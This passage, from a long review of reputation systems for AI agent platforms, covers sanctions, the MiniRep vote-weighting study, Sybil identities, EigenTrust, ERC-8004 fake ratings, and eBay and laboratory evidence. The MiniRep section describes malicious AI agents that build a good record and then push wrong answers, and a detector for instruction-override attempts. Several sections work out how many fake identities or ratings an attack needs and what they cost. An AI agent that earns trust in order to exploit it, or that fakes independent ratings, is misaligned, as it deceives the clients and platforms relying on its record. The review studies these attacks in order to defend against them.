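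Platforms could treat every new version as a new agent, but owners would lose their reputation whenever they improved their software. A compromise would keep the score but reduce the depth of the record. Clients would see that the agent did well in the past but that there is little evidence about the current version. The platform would still need a way to detect changes that owners don't report.

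### Agents that do not remember

Losing reputation can discipline an agent only if the loss affects its next decision, which requires the agent to know what it has at stake and respond to it. Johnson points out that many AI agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that the platform has just punished it. If an agent also ignores future income, the short-run condition determines whether theft pays.

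An agent's owner may remember what the agent has forgotten, and an owner who loses income or a stake can rewrite the agent's instructions or switch it off. Johnson therefore wants the platform to notify owners when violations become serious, and to publish every agent's sanctions so that agents and owners can look them up. This depends on finding an owner who accepts responsibility.

If neither the agent nor its owner responds, the platform can still limit the damage. Johnson proposes enforcing sanctions through the agent's access rights. The platform would begin with warnings, then limit how often the agent can act, suspend some of its privileges and eventually ban it. A rate limit works even if the agent doesn't remember it. But a ban applies to one identity, so the owner can escape it by registering another. Giving newcomers little voting weight reduces this risk, as does checking their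 contributions more closely in a separate queue.

Faulty software also calls for different treatment from deliberate cheating. Under Johnson's proposal, errors that look random lead to a temporary quarantine, which doesn't count as a violation, but the usual sanctions apply if the owner doesn't repair the faulty agent in time. Errors that consistently favour bad material suggest an attack. This distinction makes sense, but a clever attacker could add random errors to look faulty. The simulation of the protocol did not test any of these sanctions.

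### Judging the current answer as well as the record

A platform that can inspect work before using it doesn't have to wait for a trusted agent's score to fall. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to groups of AI agents that answer the same question. A system that weights answers only by past performance is vulnerable to agents that answer honestly for a while and then use their influence to push a wrong answer. In a group of ten, three such agents can outvote the other seven if each has more than two and a third times the weight of an honest agent.

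MiniRep estimates the quality of each new answer from its agreement with the other answers and from the verdict of a small language model trained to recognise correct ones. A separate detector looks for signs of manipulation, such as attempts to override instructions or false claims that the other agents agree. Before counting the votes, the system calculates

adjusted weight = past weight × e^(3 × (quality − median quality) − 8 × risk)

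where e is about 2.718. An answer whose quality is 0.3 below the median keeps about 41% of its past weight if it shows no sign of risk. If the detector blocks an answer, its risk is at least 0.9 and the system also multiplies its weight by 0.01. At median quality, less than a hundred-thousandth of the past weight remains, so even an excellent record can't rescue a blocked answer. Blocked agents also have less influence for several tasks afterwards, and can recover by giving answers that raise no alarm.

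The system also limits the combined weight of copies of one model. Three copies with equal weights together count for at most 1.11 times as much as one. This addresses the shared errors that make a panel of copies look more reliable than it is. The limit works only if the model behind each agent is known, so an owner who secretly swaps models could evade it.

Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep on labelling emotions in text, solving competition mathematics and writing Python programs, with 100 tasks of each kind. Every group had ten agents, three of them malicious in the attacked runs. They varied the mix of strong and weak models, which agents were malicious, and the type of attack, giving 112 attack conditions for each kind of task. They compared MiniRep with seven alternatives, including a simple majority vote and the Beta reputation system. The table gives average scores in percent, with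 the best alternative chosen separately for each comparison.

| Task and measure | No attack: best alternative | No attack: MiniRep | Attack: best alternative | Attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions, exact match | 21.50 | 21.75 | 19.59 | 21.16 |
| Emotions, partial credit (F1) | 36.42 | 34.42 | 34.87 | 33.94 |
| Mathematics, accuracy | 59.25 | 66.75 | 54.37 | 61.95 |
| Programming, tasks solved | 79.50 | 77.75 | 77.92 | 78.15 |

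MiniRep's clearest success was in mathematics, where it beat every alternative in 84 of the 112 attack conditions. Its lead there was 7.5 percentage points without an attack and 7.6 with one, so most of it seems to come from picking better answers in general, not from resisting attacks. On the other three measures, its position relative to the best alternative improved by one to two points under attack.

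The closest test of cashing in a reputation used programming tasks. Malicious agents first built up good records, and then either all of them attacked on every task or only some did. Across eight such conditions, MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, matched it in two and did worse in one. The differences were at most three tasks out of 100, and Zhang and colleagues do not test them for statistical significance. The result is compatible with some protection against such attacks, but it is weak evidence.

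The comparison also favoured MiniRep in some ways. The other reputation systems could not check the current answer, so the experiment doesn't show how much the record adds once a system has that check. MiniRep's language-model checker and its detector had trained on examples of five of the seven attack types, including both that build up a reputation first. The detector could flag at most three agents in ten, the exact number of malicious agents. All methods used stored answers that the agents had given without debate.

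MiniRep also estimates quality partly from agreement, so an honest agent that is right when the others are wrong may lose influence, as it would under the consensus rules described earlier. Because every agent answers the same question, the system can discard a bad answer and use another, which doesn't help a client whose agent has already left with the money.

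## False identities and fake ratings

Besides returning under a new name, a dishonest party can run many identities at once, posing as independent customers who praise its agent and criticise its rivals. Computer scientists call these Sybil identities. They threaten any system that combines many opinions and lets people open accounts for little or no money.

### Why more ratings do not dilute the fakes

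Suppose a translator has 40 honest ratings that average 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and wants to raise the average to 90 with fake ratings of 100. The number of fakes it needs is

honest ratings × (target − current average) / (100 − target)

which is 40 × 20 / 10, or 80. Harming a rival can take fewer. If the rival has 40 honest ratings that average 95, 15 fake ratings of 0 bring its average below 70.

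If the translator and the rival each had 400 honest ratings, the translator would need 800 fake ratings to raise their own average to 90 and 143 to pull the rival's below 70. More honest ratings raise the number of fakes required, but software can open 800 accounts almost as easily as 80. Averaging cancels out independent raters' mistakes when they go in different directions, but one party's fake ratings all push the average the same way.

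Using the median, or middle rating, limits the effect of a few extreme ratings, but anyone who supplies more than half the ratings controls the median. Against 40 honest customers, that takes only 41 identities.

### Weighting raters by their own trust

Another option is to give more weight to ratings from trusted users. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) presents such a method for file-sharing networks, where users download files from one another and some supply fakes.

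1. Each agent counts its satisfactory dealings with every other agent and subtracts the unsatisfactory ones.
2. It changes negative results to 0 and divides the rest by their sum, so the trust it gives out always adds up to 1. Nobody can gain influence by handing out enormous ratings.
3. In every round, each agent passes its trust to others in these proportions, and its new trust is whatever it receives. The rounds continue until the shares settle.
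4. In every round, a fixed share a of all trust also goes to a few agents that the operator trusted from the start, such as the network's designers.

An agent's trust in the next round is therefore

(1 − a) × trust received from others + a × its share of the starting trust

Suppose Anna, Ben and Chloe are honest agents. Anna and Ben each split their trust equally between the other two. Chloe has had two good dealings with Anna, two with Ben and one with a stranger, X, so she gives them 40%, 40% and 20% of her trust. X and a second identity, Y, belong to the same party and give all their trust to each other.

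Without step 4, trust enters the ring through Chloe's rating of X and never leaves. If all five agents start with equal trust, the ring's share of the total rises from 40% to 71% after ten rounds and 98% after 50. The table compares this with the case where Anna is the trusted starting point and a is 0.2.

| Setting | Anna | Ben | Chloe | False identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trusted start, X and Y, after 50 rounds | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 98.4% |
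| Anna trusted, X alone | 42.5% | 25.8% | 27.3% | 4.4% |
| Anna trusted, X and Y | 36.2% | 21.9% | 23.3% | 18.6% |

An agent's score can be read as the share of time a walker would spend there while moving from agent to agent, choosing each step according to the current agent's ratings. A walker who enters the ring is stuck there unless there is a trusted start, which gives the walker a one in five chance of returning to Anna at every step. The ring's total doesn't depend on the number of false identities, so 1,000 of them would still share 18.6%.

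The ring can't use bad ratings to harm a rival either, because step 2 turns them into zeros. It can only draw trust away from everybody else. But turning bad ratings into zeros also means that EigenTrust treats an agent with a bad record like one nobody has dealt with.

### How EigenTrust performed

Kamvar and colleagues simulated networks with 63 honest users, including three trusted starting points, and varying numbers of attackers. When 40% of all users belonged to a ring that supplied only fake files, about 87% of downloads were fake without EigenTrust and about 10% with it. Some of the fake downloads came from honest users, who supplied a fake file by mistake 5% of the time.

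Attackers did better when they earned some trust from honest users. If every attacker supplied genuine files half the time, 28% of downloads were fake. Attackers were even more efficient when they divided the work. Some, which the paper calls spies, supplied only genuine files and passed all their trust to partners that supplied only fakes. Spies kept their good ratings because they never supplied fakes themselves. For about 500 genuine uploads, spies and their partners got around 5,000 fake files downloaded, twice as many as when each attacker supplied both kinds.

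The simulations assumed that the network computed the trust scores correctly. In the version designed for actual use, several users calculate each score and a majority vote settles disagreements. Kamvar and colleagues warn that a group making up more than 40% of the network could influence the results, and that one attacker could create a group this large using false identities.

EigenTrust also takes 10% of downloads from users with no trust, so that newcomers can build a record. An attacker with thousands of disposable identities could fill most of this pool, supply fakes with no reputation to lose, and leave honest newcomers almost no chance of being chosen. The paper suggests making new identities harder to create, for example by requiring a puzzle that computers can't solve. A platform for AI agents would have to give the puzzle to the agents' owners.

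### Why some agents need special trust

Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric reputation function can resist Sybil identities. A function is symmetric if it looks only at the pattern of ratings, so that swapping the agents' names would simply swap their scores. (A rule that gives everybody the same score would resist them too, but it would be useless.)

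An attacker can copy an entire network by creating a false identity for every member and having these identities rate one another exactly as the real members do. A symmetric function can't distinguish the copy from the original, so the false version of the best agent scores as well as the real one.

An asymmetric function measures trust from the viewpoint of particular agents. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which such functions can resist Sybil identities, including functions based on how much trust can flow from one agent to another. In the example, each rating acts as a pipe whose width is the share of trust it carries. At most 0.9 can flow from Anna to Ben and 1.0 to Chloe, but only 0.2 can reach X because all of X's trust passes through Chloe's narrow pipe. Adding Y, or 1,000 more identities behind X, leaves X's score at 0.2, and none of the added identities can score higher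 than that.

EigenTrust with a trusted start is also asymmetric, but it doesn't have this property. X has 4.4% of the trust on its own. Adding Y raises X's own share to 10.3%, because Y sends trust back to X. A trusted start is therefore necessary but not enough. Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021) build on Cheng and Friedman's work in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* and propose minimum requirements for resisting what they call strongly beneficial Sybil attacks.

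### What trusted starting points cost

Trusted starting points make a system less open, because somebody has to choose them and everyone else depends on the choice. If Anna secretly belonged to the ring and gave all her trust to X, Ben and Chloe would end up with no trust.

Honest outsiders can also be shut out. Ten translators who do excellent work for one another, but have never worked for anyone connected to Anna, all have a score of 0. To Anna, they look the same as a ring whose members praise one another.

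Each agent could instead use itself as the starting point. Nobody would then have to accept Anna's judgment, but there would be no single public score, and disagreements between observers could again undermine cooperation. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) describes a trade-off in reputation systems between being general, working without trusted parties and resisting Sybil identities.

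*Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* proposes a protocol that limits the damage each malicious or incompetent user can do. Its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, even when the groups have incompatible tastes. But the total damage can still be large if one party can pose as any number of users.

### A cap on each identity is not enough

The same problem arises when a platform counts votes. Suppose 20 trusted agents each have a voting weight of 1, and each unproven identity has a weight of 0.05. An attacker needs only 401 false identities, with a total weight of 20.05, to outvote the trusted agents. Lowering the weight of unproven identities to 0.01 raises that number to 2,001, which is little protection if identities are almost free.

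Capping the combined weight of all unproven identities would work better. With a cap of 5, no number of fakes could outvote the trusted 20. But ten honest newcomers among 1,000 fakes would share a weight of about 0.05, so the attacker could still take away nearly all their influence. To protect newcomers as well, the platform has to work out which identities belong to the same party.

### Ratings of AI agents on blockchains

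The blockchain standard ERC-8004 came into use in January 2026. It gives AI agents lasting names and has three registries. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed it in *ERC-8004* so that agents from different organisations could find and assess one another.

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and links to a file that describes it.
- The Reputation Registry publishes clients' ratings.
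- The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

In the first draft, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. That would have kept out hostile strangers, but not an agent's own fake customers. The current version lets anyone rate an agent except its owner and authorised operators, but an owner can get around this restriction by opening another account.

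Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base blockchains from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings, but no working Validation Registry. Only 3% of agents on Ethereum, 4% on BSC and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed a service. OB-David, in *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, looked at Ethereum up to 9 June and found that about 95% of registered agents were inactive and that agents rarely rated one another.

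Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers by tracing where each reviewer's first funds came from, since an account usually needs funds for transaction fees before it can post a rating. They flagged groups whose funding led back to the same account, on one blockchain or across several, then recalculated every agent's score without the flagged reviewers.

| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
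| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Share of reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Share of rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A shared source of funds doesn't prove that two reviewers are the same party. Unrelated customers of a cryptocurrency exchange may all receive their first funds from the exchange's account. Xiong and colleagues excluded smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) as funding sources, but they don't mention excluding exchanges. The flagged shares may therefore be too high, though they may also leave out groups funded through a smart contract.

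The reviewers' behaviour is stronger evidence in some cases. On Base, one operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts made no transactions after that. On BSC, 20 reviewers with a common funder supplied 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, and 73% of them were exactly 70. These two groups are very unlikely to be independent customers, although the study doesn't examine every flagged group this closely.

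Among agents that kept at least one valid rating on Ethereum, the flagged ratings had raised the typical score by 11 points. On BSC, they had lowered it by about 9. An automated system that gives ratings of 70 will also lower the scores of agents rated above that, so the drop on BSC need not mean that reviewers were attacking rivals.

### How little a fake costs

The registry accepts almost any number as a rating. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552, averaging 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to 0. Reviewers use the same field for different things, including ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars, so an average can be meaningless even when every entry is honest.

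Limiting ratings to a range from 0 to 100 would prevent such extreme cases. But Xiong and colleagues calculate that, even then, one additional rating of 100 would raise the median agent's average to 90. Posting a rating typically cost $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BSC and $0.0027 on Base. The median Base agent with identifiable payments had received $0.70, 259 times the cost of a rating there. Xiong and colleagues don't establish whether false scores caused anybody to lose money.

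ERC-8004 warns that unfiltered ratings are vulnerable to Sybil identities. Its designers did not intend users to rely on the plain average, and its summary function requires users to specify which reviewers to count. Users therefore have to choose an initial set of reviewers to trust. The designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but according to Xiong and colleagues, these services don't exist yet.

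### Ratings backed by payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that each rating refer to a verifiable interaction, such as a completed payment. ERC-8004 has an optional field for proof of payment but doesn't check its contents. Only 0.6% of ratings on Base had such a proof, and flagged reviewers supplied 92.6% of those ratings, the same share as for ratings with no evidence.

Even a real payment doesn't show that the customer was independent. Xiong and colleagues traced 668 ratings on Base to actual payments into a shared escrow account. Their totals imply that at least 611 of these ratings came from flagged reviewers. Either some parties were paying their own agents, or the test flagged genuine customers. The payment records don't reliably show which agent a payment was for, so they can't be used to determine which explanation is correct.

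A party that pays itself gets most of the money back. Suppose a job costs 10 and the platform keeps 5%. A false customer pays 10 and the same party's agent receives 9.50, so the fake rating costs 0.50. The 80 ratings that raise the translator's average from 70 to 90 cost 40. Weighting ratings by the amount paid, another of the study's suggestions, doesn't raise the cost, since a single payment of 800 also costs 40 in fees.

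Payments offer better protection against attacks on rivals. To post 15 bad ratings, the attacker has to buy 15 jobs from the rival for 150, and the rival keeps most of that. The attacker gets 15 translations but may have no use for them.

A payment requirement would also remove most existing ratings. Only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had sent a payment of the relevant kind to anyone during the study period, and they supplied 5.1% of the ratings. Services that are free or take payment in another way would need other proof that the reviewer had used them.

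### Checking work and identifying operators

When someone can repeat the work exactly, they can check the result independently, so the number of raters doesn't matter. AgentChain's developers describe how this can work in the forum discussion of *ERC-8004*. An agent locks up a deposit and submits its result, which anyone may challenge. If someone does, the system repeatedly narrows down the disputed part of the calculation, and can isolate one step out of 4 billion in 11 rounds. It then checks that step and takes the loser's deposit.

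In principle, one honest challenger can defeat any number of false identities, because the outcome depends on a calculation, not a vote. But somebody has to check. The method also doesn't suit work such as translation, where two good results can differ. If a panel votes on quality instead, the platform has to keep false identities off the panel.

Verifying operators lets a platform limit the weight of each person or organisation instead of each account. If an attacker with 1,000 identities is one verified operator with a maximum weight of 1, 20 trusted agents outvote it by 20 to 1. To outvote them, the attacker would need 21 verified operators, so the protection depends on how hard it is to buy, borrow or forge operator credentials. The platform must also trust the issuer of those credentials, which can make mistakes or exclude people.

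Traupman argues that if a system can't prevent people from creating false identities, its best defence is to detect them and discount their ratings. Xiong and colleagues suggest grouping accounts by shared funding and capping each group's influence on platforms where operators aren't verified. Attackers who know the rule can evade it by funding every account from a different source. Honest customers who use the same exchange could be grouped together and have their combined influence capped.

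MiniRep limits the combined weight of copies of one AI model, which also reduces the influence of false identities that share a model. But without a similar limit for each operator, this can help an attacker. Suppose the limit is 1 per model. Twenty honest operators who chose the same popular model would share a weight of 1, while an attacker running false identities on two other models would have a weight of 2.

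## What markets and laboratory experiments with people show

Buyers can reward a good record without making any seller more honest. A study can measure that reward while holding sellers' conduct fixed, but to find out whether reputation improves conduct, researchers have to compare how people behave when their reputation matters to them and when it doesn't. Among the market studies, the clearest evidence that reputation improves conduct still comes from Klein and colleagues, who found that buyers became more satisfied with the same eBay sellers once those sellers could no longer retaliate against negative feedback. Most other research on eBay measures how much sellers gain from a good reputation.

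### What buyers pay for a good name

In *The value of reputation on eBay* (2006), Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues reviewed 15 earlier studies of ratings and sales. Most found that positive ratings brought sellers more money, but three found no effect. Nearly all the studies compared different sellers, and sellers with many ratings also have more experience. They may write better listings, answer questions faster or stock better goods, so buyers may be paying for those things rather than for reputation.

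Resnick and colleagues avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under every identity. He sold vintage postcards and had a net score above 2,000, with a single negative rating. He prepared pairs of similar lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his own name and the other under one of seven new names. Every buyer got the same service. The listings gave the same information in different layouts, and the two lots in each pair went on sale in different weeks so that buyers wouldn't notice the experiment.

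Across the 198 pairs, the dealer sold 63% of the lots listed under his established name and 56% of those listed under new names. Buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1% more for lots under the established name, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about −1% to 19%. Some of the premium may have come from loyal customers rather than the public score. People who had rated the dealer before the experiment accounted for 24% of the bidding on lots under his established name, compared with 11% on lots under the new names.

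Because the same honest dealer served every buyer, the experiment can't show whether the premium makes sellers behave better, but it does indicate how strong the incentive could be. A seller who kept the money for a $15 lot and shipped nothing would gain about as much as the premium earns from a dozen sales. Losing the whole premium would therefore deter a busy dealer, but one more negative rating would hardly change a net score of 2,000.

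In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues bought lots from three of their own new seller identities and left complaints that the goods were not as described. The dealer then offered 35 more pairs of lots, one of each pair under an identity with one or two complaints and the other under a new identity with none. The identities with complaints sold 40% of their lots and those without sold 46%. Neither this difference nor the difference in prices was significant.

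The sample was small, but buyers had reason to care about neutral and negative ratings. In eBay data from 1999, 2.5% of sales went wrong when a fairly new seller had one such rating, compared with 0.7% when the seller had none. The listing showed only the net score, which barely differed between the two groups, and Resnick and colleagues suspect that most buyers never clicked through to the complaints. They cite evidence that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began displaying it prominently in 2003, so a record can have no effect if people don't see it when they choose.

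### After the first complaint

A first negative rating appears to hurt a seller's sales. Cabral and Hortaçsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time and found that sales grew by 5% a week before the first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Sellers with lower ratings were also more likely to leave the site, which is a form of sorting.

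After a seller's first negative rating, later ones arrived 25% faster and had much less impact on sales. This is consistent with reputation disciplining sellers, who have more to lose from the first complaint than from later ones and so may take less care once it has arrived. But buyers may also complain more readily when someone else already has, or the seller may have become worse for an unrelated reason that led to both the first complaint and the later ones.

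The same uncertainty affects the fall in sales. Resnick and colleagues created their complaints artificially while the dealer's service stayed the same, and buyers showed no measurable reaction. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's data, the seller's behaviour could have changed around the time of the complaint. A seller who had lost interest in the business might list fewer items and serve customers badly, and sales would then fall even if no buyer read the complaint. The two studies also covered different kinds of seller, so they don't necessarily conflict.

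### Taking away the future

Laboratory experiments can show discipline more directly because the researchers control when a reputation stops being useful. In *How Effective Are Electronic Reputation Mechanisms?*, Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels (2004) had 144 students trade for 30 rounds. In each round, a buyer could keep 35 cents or spend it on an item worth 50 cents to them. A seller who received an order could ship the item and finish the round with 50 cents, or keep the buyer's money without shipping and finish with 70. The students took turns as buyer and seller and knew when the experiment would end.

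The students traded in one of three markets. In the strangers market, a buyer never met the same seller twice and knew nothing about the seller's past. The feedback market used the same pairings but showed buyers the seller's complete shipping record. In the partners market, the same two people traded with each other throughout. Buyers placed an order in 37% of encounters in the strangers market, 56% in the feedback market and 83% in the partners market. Feedback raised the number of completed trades to 2.8 times that of the strangers market, closing a little under half of the gap in completed trades between the strangers and partners markets.

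Part of this improvement came from sorting, as buyers in the feedback market ordered 65% of the time from sellers who had shipped their latest order and 33% of the time from those who hadn't. In the last two rounds, trade collapsed in the feedback and partners markets, and sellers became much less likely to ship the orders they did receive. The strangers market had no significant drop. Sorting can't explain these changes. Sellers' records were as visible as before, but a good record would soon be useless. Some sellers still shipped in their final round, so not all the honesty in the experiment depended on reputation.

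Game theory suggests that a shared record should work as well as repeated dealings with one partner if it gives buyers the same information. Bolton and colleagues found two reasons why it didn't, the first of which concerns buyers who try an unknown seller. The table shows buyers' average earnings in the feedback market and the shipping rates those earnings imply.

| Seller's record | Buyer's average payoff from ordering | Implied chance of shipping |
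|---|---|---|
| Shipped the latest order | 40 cents | 80% |
| No orders yet | 31 cents | 62% |
| Did not ship the latest order | 17 cents | 34% |

Buyers who placed no order kept 35 cents, and those who ordered from a newcomer ended up with 4 cents less on average. The order revealed whether the newcomer was honest, but other buyers benefited from that information. In the partners market, the buyer who placed the order could use the information in later rounds, and orders from untried sellers paid buyers 40 cents on average.

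Cheating also damaged buyers' trust in honest sellers. In the feedback market, when a seller had shipped the latest order, buyers bought 67% of the time if their own last purchase had arrived and 58% of the time if it hadn't. Between partners, the seller who lost a buyer's trust was the one who had let that buyer down.

The Swiss students in Wedekind and Milinski's 2000 experiment gave more readily to people with a record of giving. This preference gives everybody a reason to be generous, but the experiment doesn't show that anybody gave more in order to earn a better record. An experiment by Keser, which Resnick and colleagues summarise, comes closer to showing that. When people knew how strangers had behaved before, they entrusted more money to them, and the strangers returned more of the profits.

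Experiments have given less support to the theory of how observers should judge a refusal to help. In theory, simple standing, which excuses a donor for refusing to help a cheat, should work better than image scoring, which doesn't. Xia and colleagues report that experiments with people have not found that it does, and attribute this to imperfect information and gossip. Takács and colleagues cite studies in which scores supported cooperation less effectively when they belonged to groups instead of individuals. A plausible reason is that a member who stops contributing still benefits from the others' good reputation.

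### Why bad ratings go missing

The software in Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels' experiment recorded every sale truthfully, but on eBay before 2008, buyers who complained risked a negative rating in return. In *Engineering Trust* (2012), Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels looked for signs of this retaliation in about 700,000 transactions from 2006 and 2007.

Buyers and sellers each left a rating about 70% of the time. Both left one in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. The correlation between their ratings was 0.88 when the seller rated second and 0.35 when the buyer did. The seller rated second in more than 85% of the transactions where both sides left a neutral, negative or later withdrawn rating. Sellers who gave a negative rating after receiving one typically did so within a day.

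Buyers seem to have expected this. In more than 70% of cases where only the buyer left a bad rating, the buyer had waited until the seller left a positive one. Other dissatisfied buyers probably left no rating. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, although sellers received negative ratings only about 1% of the time. The estimate depends on assumptions about what a missing rating means, but the gap is very large.

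A site can prevent retaliation by hiding both ratings until each side has submitted one or the deadline has passed. MercadoLivre, eBay's Brazilian marketplace, hid ratings for 21 days, and buyers there left bad ratings 18.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% on the American site. Brazilian buyers may also have had more to complain about, for example because postal and payment services differed. RentACoder, a site where programmers bid for contracts, gives a better comparison because it switched to hidden ratings in 2005. The correlation between the two sides' ratings fell from 0.62 to 0.21, so retaliation and mutual praise probably became rarer. But the average rating did not change significantly, and programmers received fewer ratings.

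The loss of ratings is a drawback because the hope of getting praise in return also encourages people to report good experiences. eBay therefore kept its old system in 2007 and added detailed ratings that only buyers could give and that sellers couldn't trace to a particular buyer. In laboratory markets, Bolton and colleagues found that changing how feedback flows made reputations more accurate and led to more trust and more efficient trade. Traders could already build reputations before the change, so the experiment tested the effect of better reporting.

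### Why scores rise when conduct does not

Clients may also hold back criticism because they don't want to harm the person they are rating. Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average seller ratings rose substantially over time in five online marketplaces. They developed a way to separate greater satisfaction from lower standards, applied it to one marketplace with detailed transaction records, and attributed much of the increase there to lower standards. An earlier version of the study, *Reputation in the Long-Run* by Filippas and Horton, put this share at 35 to 45% or more, so service may also have improved.

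Rating inflation reinforces itself because future clients compare a worker's rating with everybody else's. Suppose the average rating in a marketplace is four stars, which clients give for ordinary work. Some clients start giving ordinary work five stars to avoid harming the worker, and the average rises to 4.6. Four stars now make a worker look worse than most, so other clients who want to avoid harming a worker have to give five too. Eventually nearly everybody has the top rating, and clients can no longer use ratings to mark excellent work.

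A change to the marketplace's system supports this explanation. Raters were candid when the marketplace introduced a new kind of private feedback, but scores began to rise once it made that feedback public. Hiding ratings until both sides have submitted them wouldn't remove this pressure, because a kind client would still know that a bad rating could harm the worker later.

Inflated ratings can still help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones. Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, built a model of biased ratings and matched it to eBay data and a survey. In the model, buyers could identify a seller's type with more than 95% likelihood after 25 transactions. Suppose, for example, that good sellers get a complaint on 1% of their sales and bad ones on 10%, and all other buyers give top marks. After 25 sales, 78% of the good sellers still have a perfect record, but only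 7% of the bad ones do. Buyers who know how rare complaints are can therefore learn a lot from a single one.

Rating inflation especially distorts comparisons over time. If a platform's average rating rises from 4.3 to 4.7 after it introduces a reputation score, sellers may be behaving better, bad sellers may have left, or raters may have become more lenient. The platform needs another measure of conduct, such as refunds or random inspections, to tell which happened.

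### How people treat old and recent acts

People seem to give extra weight to the latest act. In their 2004 feedback market, Bolton and colleagues estimated how each part of a seller's record affected a buyer's inclination to order. Changing the latest outcome from shipped to not shipped had about 4.6 times the effect of the same change to one earlier outcome. Most of this effect came from failures, since a recent success on its own had no significant effect. Among earlier outcomes, a failure counted about twice as much as a success.

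Cuesta and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern in an experiment where people could choose their partners. According to Xia and colleagues, the participants used all the information they had about one another's past but gave more weight to the most recent action. Reputation increased cooperation and influenced who formed links with whom, so both discipline and sorting may have contributed.

Xia and colleagues built this habit into the score in their simulations. When the latest act and the average of the last five acts, including the latest, have equal weight, the latest act makes up 60% of the score and each of the other four makes up 10%. But under exponential smoothing with an update weight of 0.1, the second-latest act counts 90% as much as the latest.

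Buyers who judge this way may forgive a cheat too quickly. In the 2004 estimates, a failure to ship lost about four fifths of its weight once the seller had shipped another order. A seller could cheat on an expensive item, then recover most of the lost reputation by shipping a cheap one. The estimates can't show whether older failures faded further, because the model gave all earlier failures the same weight.

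Few of these studies isolate the effect of reputation decay. The eBay studies did not vary how long ratings lasted. Bolton, Katok and Ockenfels compared having no record of a seller's past orders with having a complete one, so their results don't show whether showing buyers only the last five orders would have disciplined sellers as well as showing all of them.

Many online markets let the two sides withdraw a negative rating once they have settled a dispute, which should encourage sellers to put things right. In *Conflict Resolution vs. Conflict Escalation in Online Markets*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2015) tested this option in laboratory markets where both buyers and sellers could cheat. The option made conflicts worse, distorted the ratings, and reduced both trust and trustworthiness.

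Letting traders withdraw ratings by mutual agreement gives sellers another reason to retaliate. A seller who answers a complaint with a negative rating can offer to withdraw it if the buyer does the same, and on eBay a negative rating did make the other side more likely to agree to a withdrawal. In the laboratory, some buyers limited the damage by rating honestly even when this left them worse off. The problem arises when traders can negotiate the removal of ratings, and ratings that expire automatically would give them nothing to bargain over.

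## What experiments with learning agents and language models show

Researchers can rerun a population of software agents with one part of a reputation system removed, which is rarely possible in a real market. In most of these experiments, though, agents see one another's past moves or opinions, not a score earned through validated work.

### Agents that learn by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and repeats the ones that bring more reward. The reputation labels "good" and "bad" have no meaning for the program at first, so a population could learn to help agents labelled "bad" as easily as those labelled "good". Learners have to converge on both how to treat each label and which acts deserve it, as Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021) describe in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents often settled on conventions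 that didn't support cooperation.

A learner that tries helping loses payoff immediately and gets something back only if enough others already treat helpers better. In the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1, suppose a share s of the population are fixed agents that help only those with a good reputation, and the rest ignore reputations. If reputations are accurate and depend on the last act, helping brings an extra 5s in the next round, so it is worthwhile once s exceeds 20%. A minority of fixed agents can therefore start cooperation in a population of learners, and Anastassacos and colleagues used such agents to steer the others.

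Fixed agents probably have less influence when the others also have to learn how to assign reputations, because the learners' early judgements make reputations less informative. Suppose fixed agents make up half the population and assign half the reputations, all correctly, while learners assign the other half at random. A helper then gets a good reputation 75% of the time and a refuser 25%. If half the population acts on reputations, the extra income from helping is 5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, only 0.25 more than the cost of helping.

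Anastassacos and colleagues stabilised cooperation even in this harder case by also rewarding each agent for how well its strategy would do against a copy of itself. But this reward favours cooperation even if the agents ignore reputations, because two copies that help each other earn 4 each per round, while two that refuse earn nothing.

*Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Yao and colleagues, 2025) presents a later method, LR2, which doesn't prescribe rules for assigning reputations. Each agent learns when to cooperate and what reputation to give its neighbours, and the method uses these reputations to adjust the rewards from which agents learn. Cooperation persisted in several dilemmas in which agents play only with their neighbours, partly because cooperators formed clusters. Because the training itself ties rewards to reputation, the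 result doesn't show that a good reputation would benefit an agent through other agents' behaviour alone.

### Language models with opinions of one another

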